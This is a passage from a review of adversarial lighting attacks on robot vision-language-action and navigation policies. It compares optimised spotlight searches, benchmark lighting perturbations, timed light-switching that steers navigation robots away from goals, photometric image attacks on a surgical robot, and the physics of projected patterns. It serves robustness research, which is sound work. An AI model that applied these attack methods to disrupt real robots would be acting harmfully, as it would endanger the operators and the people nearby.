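Here, the search accounts for at least half of the added failures for every policy. Random patches barely affect π0.5 and have a modest effect on UniVLA, but the optimised patch raises UniVLA's failure rate to nearly five times its rate in normal light. Testing only random patches would therefore understate UniVLA's vulnerability to light.

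Failure rates differed widely between suites, which the averages don't show. On Spatial, the light made no clear difference to UniVLA, which failed in 11% of attempts in normal light, 5% under random light and 12% under optimised light. OpenVLA did worst on Long, where it failed in 46.3%, 60% and 89% of attempts under the same three conditions. Long's tasks have multiple steps, and failing one step fails the whole attempt.

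Liu, Ruan and colleagues report that typical failures under the changed light were incomplete grasps and movements that stopped too early. They also tested a real arm, with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, on tasks that involved putting one object into another. They report failures and jerky movements under extreme lighting, but the main text gives no success rates for these tests. In simulation, further training on the harmful settings reduced π0.5's failure rate under optimised light from 12.3% to 6.3%, while its failure rate in normal conditions rose from 4.0% to 5.0%.

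### Why the two studies disagree

OpenVLA is the only policy that both studies tested in simulation. The table gives its success rates on the three suites that both studies used, with the failure rates from *Eva-VLA* converted to success rates.

| Suite | Normal, FLARE study | Optimised, FLARE study | Normal, *Eva-VLA* | Random, *Eva-VLA* | Optimised, *Eva-VLA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.0% | 1.6% | 84.7% | 72% | 45% |
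| Object | 64.8% | 11.2% | 88.4% | 66% | 52% |
| Long (LIBERO-10) | 54.8% | 10.4% | 53.7% | 40% | 11% |

On Long, the two searches do almost equal harm, but on Spatial and Object, FLARE's lamps are far more harmful. Colour is a likely reason. A lamp with a saturated colour can make a red object and a blue one look the same. A colourless patch can do that only by overexposing them, and *Eva-VLA* excludes complete overexposure. FLARE's simulator also renders the shadows its lamps cast.

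The same difference may explain why random lighting has a large effect in one study and a small one in the other. FLARE draws its random lamps from the full range of colours, so many are strongly coloured. If most coloured lamps make the policy fail, a search can improve only slightly on random choice, whereas it can improve a lot if most colourless patches are harmless.

The other possible explanation is the choice of policy. In FLARE's simulated tests, SmolVLA's image and language parts had their usual pretraining, but Watanabe and colleagues trained the part that produces the movements from scratch, using only LIBERO's simulated recordings of these tasks. The π0.5 model in *Eva-VLA* started from much broader robot experience, and its performance hardly dropped. Yet the physical spotlight sharply reduced π0.5's success in the ball task, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Testing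 π0.5 in simulation with FLARE's random lamps would help to separate the two explanations, but neither study did this.

Results for robots that move around a building fall between the two. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025), attacks with random light intensity succeeded in 12% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and task, and attacks with optimised intensity succeeded in 47% to 100%.

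### The part that shadows may play

MuJoCo, the physics engine used in FLARE's simulated tests, also computes the spotlight's shadows. A policy trained mostly on evenly lit scenes may cope with faint shadows but fail when a single strong lamp casts dark, sharp-edged ones across the table. If so, some of the failures in simulation come from the shadows rather than the lamp's colour or brightness.

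A policy trained on recordings of a real arm would have seen at least some shadows, so the simulated results could exaggerate how much a spotlight affects a real robot. Running the optimised lamps with shadows switched off would show how much the shadows contribute to the effect.

### Who could carry out the search

With 300 lamps and five tasks for each, the search takes at least 1,500 attempts. With a 15-second limit per attempt, a real arm could move for more than six hours, plus the time to put the objects back and adjust the lamp. The attacker also needs matching runs in normal light. *Eva-VLA* requires even more of the attacker, because its score depends on the commands that the policy sends to the arm.

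Nearly all owners would notice a stranger running their robot 1,500 times, so a realistic attacker would have to search on a copy. This is feasible if the owner uses a public model without changes, but owners normally train the model further on recordings of their own robot, and the attacker wouldn't have that version. The attacker would also need a simulation of the workspace. Even with full knowledge of the set-up, Watanabe and colleagues used the real robot to choose the lamp for their physical tests. They searched in simulation for several candidates, limited to red, green and blue, then tried them on the arm and kept the most effective one.

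This objection counts against optimised lighting much more than against random lighting. If a lamp with random settings stops SmolVLA in most attempts, an attacker needs no copy, no simulation and no record of the gripper's path. They could just aim a coloured lamp at the table, watch, and change the colour if the robot still works.

A more basic objection is that someone who can install a lamp beside a robot can usually do something simpler, such as covering the camera, moving the objects or unplugging the robot. The lamp's advantages are that it leaves the equipment intact, can work from outside the camera's view, and may be mistaken by staff for ordinary lighting. But a strongly coloured spotlight on a work table is hard to overlook, and anyone can end the attack by switching it off. The attack makes most sense where nobody watches the robot, or where the attacker wants the failures to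 look like faults in the robot.

Watanabe and colleagues largely accept this. They describe FLARE and their defence as "analytical tools" for exposing how sensitive these policies are, and say they did not set out to build a definitive attack. They also cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark in which four leading policies fell from at least 90% success to nearly zero after small changes to the tasks and the positions of objects. They argue that if policies are that fragile, almost any attack may succeed.

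This is a good defence of the method. A developer testing their own policy has all the access the search needs, and a few hours on one graphics card is a short time to spend finding a lamp setting that reliably causes failures. It also changes how the random-lighting results should be read. SmolVLA fails under most lamps drawn from a very wide range, including saturated reds, greens and blues that few workplaces use, so its 7.8% success rate under those lamps is not an estimate of how it would do beside a window or under a different ceiling light.

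## How much ordinary lighting changes matter

Researchers disagree about how well current policies handle ordinary changes in light, such as a cloudy afternoon or a new ceiling lamp, and the LIBERO-Plus paper contains support for both views. In the introduction, Fei and colleagues list failure under changed lighting among the core weaknesses of VLA models, but in their results they find the models fairly resistant to lighting and background changes, which they call "more superficial, low-level visual changes".

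Earlier studies also had conflicting results. *The Colosseum* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found lighting among the most harmful changes to a simulated scene, while *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found it among the easier changes for a real robot to handle.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation Facing Threats*, tested LLaRA, an early VLA model, on 14 simulated tasks. Its average failure rate rose from 14.0% to 18.6% with brightened images and to 21.2% with darkened ones, compared with 60.8% for blurred ones. But they changed the brightness by multiplying all the pixel values by one factor instead of simulating a lamp, so no shadows moved or colours shifted. The small increase in failures is therefore evidence only about uniform changes in brightness.

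### What LIBERO-Plus changes

LIBERO-Plus alters the standard LIBERO tasks in seven ways, one of which is light. The light changes have four settings:

- the colour of the light that surfaces reflect, which can go as far as pure red
- the direction of a parallel light source, which lights the whole scene as the sun does
- the strength of highlights on shiny surfaces
- whether the arm and the objects cast shadows

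Fei and colleagues generated 2,000 altered tasks for each of the seven kinds of change and ran ten policies on them. The table shows seven of the ten policies. Nora is a VLA model with 3 billion parameters, and WorldVLA also learns to predict the next camera image.

| Policy | Cameras | Standard tasks | Changed light | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Third-person | 76.5% | 4.4% | 72.1 |
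| Nora | Third-person | 87.9% | 31.0% | 56.9 |
| WorldVLA | Third-person | 79.1% | 29.4% | 49.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera | Third-person | 95.3% | 68.2% | 27.1 |
| π0 | Third-person and wrist | 94.2% | 79.6% | 14.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Third-person and wrist | 97.1% | 85.8% | 11.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together | Third-person and wrist | 97.6% | 91.6% | 6.0 |

Changing the light lowers the ten policies' scores by an average of 30 points. Rearranging the objects has about the same effect, while moving the camera lowers scores by 62 points and starting the arm in a different pose lowers them by 60. The effect of lighting depends mostly on the policy, and few policies are close to the average. Five of the ten lose less than 15 points, while three lose about 50 or more.

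The scores also depend on the mix of light settings. For the released benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most policies had solved and evened out the number of tasks per setting, which left 1,142 light tasks. All ten policies scored higher under changed light on the released set, even though removing easy tasks should lower the scores. Nora rose from 31.0% to 45.7% and UniVLA from 59.1% to 69.0%, probably because the first set contained more of the harmful settings. A single percentage for "changed light" is therefore an average over an arbitrary mix, and scores from the two sets aren't comparable.

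### How much the wrist camera explains

Fei and colleagues credit the wrist camera for much of the policies' resistance to changed light. When they replaced the images from every camera with black frames, success fell to nearly zero, so the policies do depend on camera images. When they blacked out only the third-person camera, three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks. They infer that the wrist camera's close-up view provides stable information about shape and contact, while changed light mainly affects the view of the whole scene.

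The wrist view was enough for roughly half the tasks, but the lighting stayed the same throughout the test, so it didn't measure whether changed light affects that view. A direct test would change the light in one camera's image at a time and compare how much performance drops.

The success rates under changed light also suggest that the third-person view remained useful. If changed light had made it worthless, the policies with two cameras should have dropped to about the level of the blackout test. The three in the table above scored 79.6% or more. (A black frame is itself an unfamiliar image, so the comparison is rough.)

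The best evidence that a wrist camera helps comes from Fei and colleagues' tests of OpenVLA-OFT with and without one. Removing the camera increased the loss under changed light from 11.3 to 27.1 points. That benefit of about 16 points is much too small to explain why OpenVLA lost 72.1 points, 45 more than the single-view OpenVLA-OFT. Both models start from the same pretrained model, so most of the gap between OpenVLA and the full OpenVLA-OFT must come from differences in later training or in how they produce actions. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time in coarse steps, whereas OpenVLA-OFT outputs a chunk of finely graded actions, but the experiment does not show which of the differences in training or output matters.

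### Policies from 2026

Several newer policies lose little or no performance under LIBERO-Plus's lighting changes. One is MCF-Proto, which Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*. It changes only the last stage of a VLA model, which produces the movements. Another is ABot-M0, a VLA model with an added module for scene geometry, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *RoboSeed*. A comparison table in *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on policies that also learn to predict future video, covers further policies.

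| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Changed light | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCF-Proto | 97.7% | 98.3% | Yang and colleagues |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 96.9% | *ΔWAM* |
| ABot-M0 | 98.6% | 96.2% | *ΔWAM* |
| ABot-M0 with a different vision-language model | 96.8% | 94.9% | Ma and colleagues |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 91.8% | *ΔWAM* |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 88.2% | *ΔWAM* |

MCF-Proto scored slightly higher under changed light, but the two columns come from different sets of tasks, so this does not mean the change helped. Its lead over older policies is probably smaller than it looks, because Yang and colleagues compare it with OpenVLA-OFT's 85.8% on the first set of light tasks. OpenVLA-OFT scored 88.7% on the released set.

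High scores would mean less if the policies had trained on similar lighting. Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO, with no extra training for LIBERO-Plus, and Yang and colleagues also used the standard recordings, so these policies did not train on the benchmark's altered scenes. They could still have trained on images with changed brightness and colour, a common option in training software, though neither paper reports using it. The scores alone don't show what images the policies in the *ΔWAM* table trained on.

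Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on altered scenes, using more than 20,000 successful recordings, including up to 4,000 with changed light. Success under changed light rose only from 92.7% to 94.9%, while success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The policy already coped well with the benchmark's lighting changes, so it had little room to improve on them.

Ma and colleagues report that ABot-M0 completed 94.9% of the tasks under changed light, but 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% from a different starting pose. This suggests that accidentally moving the camera is a bigger practical risk for such a policy than changing the lighting.

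### Brightness and shadow at three strengths

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The brightness test makes the simulated light stronger or weaker by 0.1, 0.4 or 0.75 on the simulator's scale. The shadow test dims the main and background lights and changes the main light's direction. At its strongest, it cuts the main light to 34% of its original strength and the background light to half, and turns the main light's direction by up to 30 degrees. Neither test changes the light's colour.

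The table gives success rates for four of the policies. GR00T-N1.7 is a general robot policy from NVIDIA.

| Policy | Undisturbed | Brightness: mild / medium / strong | Shadow: mild / medium / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 74.0 / 75.0 / 74.5% | 74.0 / 75.5 / 74.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 62.0 / 66.5 / 61.0% | 63.0 / 63.0 / 62.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 68.5 / 67.0 / 65.0% | 67.5 / 66.0 / 65.0% |
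| UniVLA | 79.0% | 56.0 / 52.5 / 45.0% | 52.5 / 52.0 / 37.0% |

π0.5 scored 23 points lower after a barely visible change in brightness, and a far larger change didn't lower its score any more than that, which would be strange if brightness were the cause. Other results from the same benchmark also suggest that it isn't. π0.5 fell to 74.5% when the images had very mild compression, to 76.0% when the reported joint angles were wrong by about half a degree, and to 73.5% when the robot skipped one command in 20. It scored 75.5% with one unrelated object added to the scene, but 93.0% with five.

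Such different and mostly trivial disturbances are unlikely to do the same amount of damage. More likely, the disturbed runs also differed from the undisturbed ones in some other way, such as a test software setting. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the disturbance. Comparing the mild and strong settings is safer, because any such difference should affect both equally.

On that comparison, stronger changes in light made no clear difference to π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 or OpenVLA-OFT. UniVLA lost another 11 points with brightness and 15.5 with shadow. With 200 attempts per setting, the loss from shadow is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss from brightness is less certain. In both *LIBERO-MOR* and LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 tolerated ordinary changes in simulated light and UniVLA was more sensitive.

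### How the benchmark results fit with FLARE's

LIBERO-Plus and FLARE agree on OpenVLA, which failed in the great majority of attempts under both LIBERO-Plus's lighting and FLARE's optimised lamps. The results conflict for newer policies, which were mostly unaffected by LIBERO-Plus's lighting. In FLARE, SmolVLA's performance collapsed in simulation under random lamps, and SmolVLA and π0.5 also had failures on a real arm. LIBERO-Plus did not test SmolVLA, so part of the conflict may come from differences between policies.

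#### Earlier training on robots

Fei and colleagues suggest that broad and varied training makes policies more robust, and π0.5's results fit this. But OpenVLA has the largest loss of all, even though it trained on more than 970,000 robot recordings before being adapted to LIBERO. By contrast, Yang and colleagues describe no robot training for MCF-Proto before its 40,000 steps on LIBERO, which started from a general vision-language model. The SmolVLA policy that failed in FLARE's simulated tests also learned its movements only from LIBERO, so a lack of robot experience can't by itself explain its failure. Size could be part of the explanation, because MCF-Proto's vision-language model, with about 4 billion parameters, is much larger than SmolVLA. But OpenVLA is larger still, so size alone is not enough.

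#### Colour and strength of the light

LIBERO-Plus does include coloured light, and the average scores limit how much harm it can have done. MCF-Proto failed about 19 of the 1,142 light tasks. If a quarter of those tasks changed the colour and all 19 failures were among them, MCF-Proto still completed 93% of the coloured tasks. The same calculation gives a minimum of 80% for ABot-M0 in Ma and colleagues' test. For OpenVLA-OFT, which had 129 failures, the minimum is only 55%, so a policy with a good overall score could still fail nearly half the coloured tasks.

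Coloured light therefore doesn't defeat every policy. Its effect probably depends on how much light of other colours remains in the scene. A small amount of white light keeps a blue ball distinguishable from a red one, and changing the colour of one simulated lamp leaves any other lamp in the scene white. FLARE's search can raise both the saturation and the strength of its spotlight until little other colour is left. FLARE's results can't be compared directly with the benchmarks' results until the benchmarks report how much white light remains in their coloured scenes.

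#### A spotlight against light over the whole scene

In simulation, the colour of the light seems to matter more than its shape. The random patches of light in *Eva-VLA* were local but colourless, and they barely affected π0.5.

On a real arm, the camera's automatic exposure can compensate for an even drop in light, as it probably did in Cowling's test, but not for a bright spot. Benchmarks without automatic exposure may therefore exaggerate the harm from dim rooms and understate the harm from spotlights.

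#### Shadows

One of LIBERO-Plus's four light settings turns shadows on, so policies that score above 95% must handle ordinary shadows. The strong, sharp-edged shadow from a single nearby lamp is harder to handle, and neither benchmark tests it separately.

OpenVLA's results with shadows are hard to reconcile. If a quarter of the first 2,000 light tasks only switched shadows on, OpenVLA would have completed fewer than 18% of those tasks, even if all its successes came from them. Yet in Watanabe and colleagues' normal-light runs, which also had shadows on, it completed 84.0% of attempts on the Spatial suite. Perhaps the LIBERO-Plus tasks changed several settings at once, fewer than a quarter of them only switched shadows on, or the two set-ups differed in some other way. Until someone resolves this, OpenVLA's 4.4% success rate is weak evidence about any particular kind of light.

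#### Number of cameras

The arm in Watanabe and colleagues' physical tests had a wrist camera, and the undefended policies still failed under the spotlight, so a wrist camera is not sufficient protection. This is compatible with the benefit that Fei and colleagues measured. A wrist camera helps when the light spoils one view more than the other, but a lamp aimed at the table also colours the objects in the wrist camera's close-up view, which can still show a ball's shape but not its original colour.

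#### Memorised positions

LIBERO may understate the damage from lighting changes, because policies tested on it seem to rely on remembered positions more than on recognising objects. Fei and colleagues drew that conclusion after they moved the target objects and success fell sharply. OpenVLA-OFT also did about as well as before on the Object suite after they deleted the written instruction. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the policies usually went for the original one, and success dropped almost to zero.

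A policy that moves to a remembered position may only need the image to recognise which scene it is in, which is possible even when the colours are wrong. In the physical two-ball test, the arm had to tell red from blue, so the same loss of colour would do more harm. If policies do rely on remembered positions in LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark measures how well they repeat familiar movements in new light more than how well they find objects in it. This reliance can't explain why SmolVLA failed under random lamps on LIBERO, where remembered positions were just as available.

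#### Several changes at once

Real rooms rarely change in only one way. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, using 2,000 attempts for each condition, and found that it consistently did worse than it would if the two effects were independent. If changed light left 90% of the original successes and a moved camera left 60%, for example, independent effects would leave 54% when both occurred. A policy that passes a lighting test on an otherwise unchanged table may therefore do worse where the camera, the objects and the light have all shifted a little since the demonstrations.

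None of these scores can be converted into a failure rate for a working robot. Chen and colleagues weight every disturbance and strength equally, and note that a real workplace would need different weights. For lighting, setting those weights would require recording the light at the robot's own workspace over days and seasons, along with the camera's settings and the outcome of each attempt.

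## Lighting that changes while the robot works

FLARE's lamp keeps one setting for the whole attempt. An attacker who can change the light during the task can also disturb the robot when a mistake matters most, for example as the gripper closes on an object, or disturb it slightly at many steps so that errors build up.

### Why timing matters

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how the timing of a disturbance affects robot arms, using camera faults instead of light. In simulation, they replaced one camera's image with a black frame, either from the start of an attempt or only after the gripper closed. π0.5 completed 95.3% of attempts with normal images, 23.3% when the third-person camera was black from the start, and 66.0% when it went black after the gripper closed.

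The early fault lowered the success rate more, probably because more of the task remained. But a late fault can make the robot drop the object. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 1.3% in normal conditions. A version trained without the arm's joint positions dropped it in 28.7%. The most damaging time for a disturbance therefore depends on whether the attacker wants an unfinished task or a dropped object.

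A light can only affect the policy if it changes an image that the policy uses. An arm that finishes a chunk of 50 actions between images, as SmolVLA's did, uses a new image only about every 1.7 seconds. If the camera exposes each image for 0.05 seconds, a 0.1-second flash at a random moment has only about a 9% chance of overlapping with one that the policy uses. If it does overlap, the policy plans the next 1.7 seconds of movement from a spoiled image. An attacker who doesn't know when the robot takes its images would do better with changes that last a second or more. (Much faster changes can draw stripes across a single image, which is how some laser attacks work.)

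Changing the light also exploits the delay in automatic exposure. If Cowling's cameras had raised their exposure tenfold in the dark room and the light had then suddenly returned, the first images would have been ten times too bright, and anything that normally records above 10% of the maximum would have clipped.

### Switching the lights on a navigation robot

The most detailed study of changing light, *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (November 2025), is about simulated robots that move around a house. It describes two attacks on them, one that uses steady light and one that switches the light on and off. The paper was a poster at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

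The researchers attacked two navigation policies. SPOC learned by imitating the shortest routes through simulated homes, and FLaRe is SPOC trained further by trial and error. (FLaRe is unrelated to FLARE, the spotlight search.) The robot had three tasks: finding a named kind of object (ObjectNav), finding one and picking it up (Fetch), and entering every room (RoomVisit). The paper reports 576 episodes in total, but its test sets of 200, 200 and 172 add up to 572.

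The attacker controls the brightness of a single light that covers the whole scene. The static attack searches for one harmful brightness for each episode. The software tries a slightly brighter and a slightly darker setting, runs the whole episode under each, and usually moves towards the one with the higher score:

score = Σ (t ÷ T) × distance from the goal at step t

T is the number of steps in the episode. Later steps count more because a robot can often correct an early detour. The search stops as soon as the robot fails, or after a set number of rounds.

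The dynamic attack switches the light between off and the brightness found by the static search. At every step, the software works out what the robot would do next with the light on and with it off, then picks the setting that would turn the robot's heading further from the direction of the goal. If the robot would face 20 degrees away from the goal with the light on and 50 degrees away with it off, the software turns the light off. Small turns in the wrong direction can add up over successive steps.

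Both attacks work without the policy's weights, but they require the robot's position and the goal's location. The dynamic attack also requires the robot's heading and how the robot reacts to two versions of the same moment. A simulator can supply both versions, but in a real building the attacker would need a copy of the policy and a good model of the rooms.

The table shows the share of episodes that succeeded in normal light but failed under attack. For comparison, the researchers tried one random brightness per episode and an attack that searches for harmful wall textures. They also switched the light at random moments, as many times per episode as the dynamic attack did.

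| Policy and task | Random brightness | Wall textures | Static attack | Random switching | Static and dynamic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, ObjectNav | 23.2% | 54.9% | 60.4% | 85.9% | 96.2% |
| SPOC, Fetch | 75.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, RoomVisit | 23.8% | 50.6% | 52.4% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| FLaRe, ObjectNav | 12.2% | 37.6% | 47.3% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| FLaRe, Fetch | 17.3% | 54.0% | 68.8% | 74.3% | 93.6% |
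| FLaRe, RoomVisit | 15.1% | 45.5% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 74.8% |

Setting one brightness for every episode does far less damage than the static attack, which makes the robot fail about half the time or more. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran SPOC on ObjectNav at 21 brightness levels, from zero to twice the standard value. Its success rate differed by just under ten percentage points between the best and worst levels. The static attack is more effective because it can try different levels in each episode until the robot fails.

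The comparison favours the search, as in the FLARE study, because the random baseline gets only one try per episode. If every random brightness had an independent chance of causing a failure, three to seven tries would match the static attack in every case except SPOC on Fetch. The number may be higher, because some episodes are harder to disrupt than others, so the tries are probably not independent.

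Some of the failures may also have nothing to do with light. The percentages for SPOC on ObjectNav imply 106 successes in normal light in the main comparison, but a different number in other experiments with the same policy and task. The robot's results therefore seem to vary from run to run, and an attack that gets several tries has more chances to be credited with a failure that light didn't cause. The paper doesn't report how often a successful episode fails when repeated in normal light.

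The two 100% results for SPOC on Fetch also need caution. Its other results there are exactly three-quarters and seven-eighths, so SPOC's results on this task could come from as few as eight successful episodes.

### How much the timing of the switches added

Comparing random with timed switching shows how much of the dynamic attack's extra harm comes from choosing the right moments. Timing mattered a lot for FLaRe on Fetch, where the percentages imply that random switching caused 81 failures out of 109 and timed switching caused 102. It made almost no difference for SPOC on RoomVisit, where the counts were 57 and 58 out of 82. In three of the five cases where the dynamic attack could improve on the static one, random switching provided about 70% or more of the improvement.

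Allowing more switches also made the attack more successful. With up to three switches per episode, the attack on SPOC in ObjectNav succeeded in 65.1% of cases, only slightly more than with steady light. With no limit, it succeeded in 96.2%, and the average episode lasted 234 steps instead of 115 in normal light. This fits the idea that small errors accumulate.

For FLaRe on Fetch, switching the light once raised the attack's success rate from 68.8% to 84.4%. If the light starts on, a single switch leaves it off for the rest of the episode, so the extra failures could come from the long period without it rather than from the timing of the switch.

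Fetch is the closest of the three tasks to the work of a robot arm, and FLaRe's 93.6% is a reason to test changing light on arms, but it is weak evidence about grasping. The dynamic attack is designed to turn the robot away from the goal and doesn't take the gripper into account. The results also don't separate robots that never reached the object from those that reached it but failed to pick it up. An arm fixed to a table can't get lost in the same way. The study also took place entirely in simulation, with no real camera adjusting its exposure.

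### Edited images on a surgical robot

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, tested a real robot but altered its camera images in software instead of changing the light. They used the research version of the da Vinci surgical robot on phantoms, which are soft models of human tissue. In debridement, the removal of dead tissue, the gripper had to pick up a piece of foam and put it in a container. In suturing, it had to push a needle through a raised wound. They trained ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0 for these tasks, using images from one fixed camera and the robot's joint positions.

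The paper compares three ways of altering the images. The first adds the same faint pattern to every image, and the second calculates a new faint pattern for each one. The third, the Temporal Photometric Attack, trains a small network to alter each image in a way that looks like a natural change in brightness or contrast. Once trained, the network takes 4 to 20 milliseconds per image. The second method took about five seconds per image for Diffusion Policy, which is far too slow for a moving robot.

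The training of the photometric network balances two aims:

loss = attack loss + λ × ‖altered image − plausible lighting change‖²

The second term penalises images that differ from the result of an ordinary change in brightness, contrast or gamma, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The network can still change pixels separately if this helps the attack enough to outweigh the penalty, so the result may not be something a lamp could produce. All three methods are white-box attacks, and the attacker must also be able to edit the camera feed before it reaches the policy.

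Each method had a disruptive form, which pushed the policy's action as far as possible from the normal one, and a steering form, which pushed it in a direction chosen by the attacker. Jin and colleagues ran ten physical trials per condition, 560 in total. The table gives the successes out of ten for the photometric attack. The last column shows how much steering changed the movement of the chosen joint, wrist pitch, as a percentage of its original movement.

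| Policy and task | Normal images | Random noise | Disruptive attack | Steering attack | Change in the chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, debridement | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 4.6% |
| Diffusion Policy, debridement | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.9% |
| π0, debridement | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.1% |
| ACT, suturing | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Diffusion Policy, suturing | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| π0, suturing | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |

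The paper's headline result is an average 61% fall in success across all three methods and both forms of attack. The 61% is in percentage points, from about 72% to 11%, so the attacks removed more than four-fifths of the successes.

In the disruption tests, the photometric attack stopped all 60 attempts, while random noise had little effect. The noise comparison shows only that the policies don't fail after just any small change to the image. Jin and colleagues would have to compare the attack with random brightness and contrast changes of the same size to find out whether plausible lighting changes are harmful in themselves. The photometric changes were often larger than the faint patterns. They scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 means an identical image, while the two other methods scored at least 0.90.

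The steering results are much weaker. If the wrist normally turns 30 degrees in one direction, a 4.6% change adds 1.4 degrees and a 0.7% change adds 0.2 degrees. Jin and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller in suturing because the phantom resists the movement. They argue that small changes at each step can add up to a large, dangerous movement, and they show examples of the gripper drifting in the chosen direction. However, they didn't measure how often the attack caused the intended harm.

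In debridement, the method that calculates a new pattern for each image moved the wrist slightly in the wrong direction, by an average of 1.1% for Diffusion Policy and 0.6% for π0. Both policies still failed in every attempt, so their failures are not evidence that the method controlled the wrist.

A photometric attack trained on ACT also disrupted π0 in suturing, so an attacker may not need the weights of the exact policy in use. The attacker would still need recordings of the same task, because attacks trained on debridement worked poorly on suturing.

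The study edited images digitally and used no lamp, so it does not show that a lamp could stop a surgical robot. It does give a rough upper limit on how much subtle changes that look like lighting can steer one. An attacker who could edit every pixel and knew the policy's weights still achieved little measured steering, and someone with a lamp would have much less control. The limit doesn't apply to conspicuous light, such as a strong red spotlight, because the photometric attack had to keep its images plausible.

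### Tests with real changing light

No published experiment appears to measure what changing physical light alone does to a manipulation policy. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Beyond the Patch*. They placed an object with a deceptive printed texture near a real arm with a wrist camera, and used an LED monitor to cast changing light on the scene. The arm only had to reach a target, not grasp it.

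Under various steady lights, the arm missed its target in 67% to 73% of attempts in one of Lee and colleagues' two set-ups and 60% to 67% in the other. Under changing light, it missed in 50% of attempts in both. The changing light seems to have weakened the effect of the deceptive texture more than it disrupted the policy. The light wasn't tested without the textured object, so its own effect is unknown. But the arm still reached its target half the time with both present, so this light was far from enough to disable it.

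*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes changing light, without an attacker, in a simulated household benchmark. In one test, the light drops to a quarter of its strength and returns every two to three seconds while the robot takes a product from a shelf. In another, the robot has to press a coffee machine's button during brief flashes and changes in side lighting. The reported robustness score combines these two tests with four in which a person moves the objects, so it doesn't show the effect of light alone. The researchers also tested some tasks on a real robot, but again reported only a combined score.

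*Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,000 attempts with a real robot arm under six preset conditions from a programmable LED panel, including dim light, strong side light and pure red, green and blue. Researchers could use the same kind of panel to test the effect of changing light directly. They could compare steady light with random and timed switching at the same average brightness, first with the camera's exposure locked and then with automatic exposure.

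## Projected patterns and shaped light against image recognition

Unlike a lamp, which casts one colour at a time, a projector can send a different colour to each point on an object and so draw false edges, textures and markings on it. A projector with 800 × 600 pixels and three colour channels has 1.44 million values to set, compared with six in FLARE's search. The attacker's task is also harder because the camera doesn't record the pattern as designed.

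Researchers developed these attacks mainly on image classifiers, models that give a picture a label such as "mug" or "teddy". An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is much harder because the classifier must give the specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

### From projector to camera

Gnanasambandam and colleagues describe what happens to each point of the pattern with one formula:

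g = V · M(f) + b

The attacker sends three colour values, f, to the projector, whose response curve, M, converts them into amounts of light. V is a 3 × 3 grid of numbers that combines the surface's colour with the camera's sensitivity. One of its entries, for example, is how much of the projector's green light reaches the camera's red channel. The offset b comes from the other light in the room, and g is the colour the camera records. V and b vary from point to point with the surface.

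A projector can only add light, so it can't make a point darker than b. To get around this, attackers first light the whole object with plain grey at about half of the projector's range, then brighten or darken each point from there. The "normal" images in these studies therefore show an object already lit by the projector. The researchers also measure an attack's visibility against this grey light, not ordinary room light.

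The formula also implies that an attacker can reach only some colours. Suppose a camera records 0.2 from a perfectly white surface under the room light, and up to 0.8 more from the projector. For a surface that reflects a share s of the light, the camera records s × (0.2 + p), where p is the projector's contribution on a white surface, from 0 to 0.8. The attacker starts by projecting grey, with p at 0.4, and needs to brighten one pixel by 0.1.

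| Surface | Projector off | Plain grey | Full power | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light grey card (s = 0.6) | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Black plastic (s = 0.05) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The card can easily reach the required value. The black plastic reflects so little light that a projector at full power produces only a fifth of the required increase, and the attacker would need one three times as strong.

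Strong colours are also hard to change. The red ball from the earlier example reflects 80% of red light and 10% of green and blue. If the projector adds only blue light, at full power, the camera records (0.16, 0.02, 0.10), so red is still the strongest channel. For blue to overtake red, the projected light would have to be more than seven times as strong as the room light, and here it is four times as strong. This projector therefore can't make the ball look blue in this room, though a pattern might still confuse a policy that has to find the red ball.

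Bright surroundings reduce the contrast of projected patterns. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 2,000-lumen projector, a common office model, lighting one square metre with 2,000 lux. In an office with 500 lux of ambient light, the white parts of the pattern are five times as bright as the black parts. On a sunny day with 18,000 lux, they are only 11% brighter.

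A projector is better suited to attacking a robot's table than a road, because the table is usually indoors and the target is small. If the same projector concentrated all its light on a 30-centimetre square, it would add about 22,000 lux.

### Predicting what the camera will record

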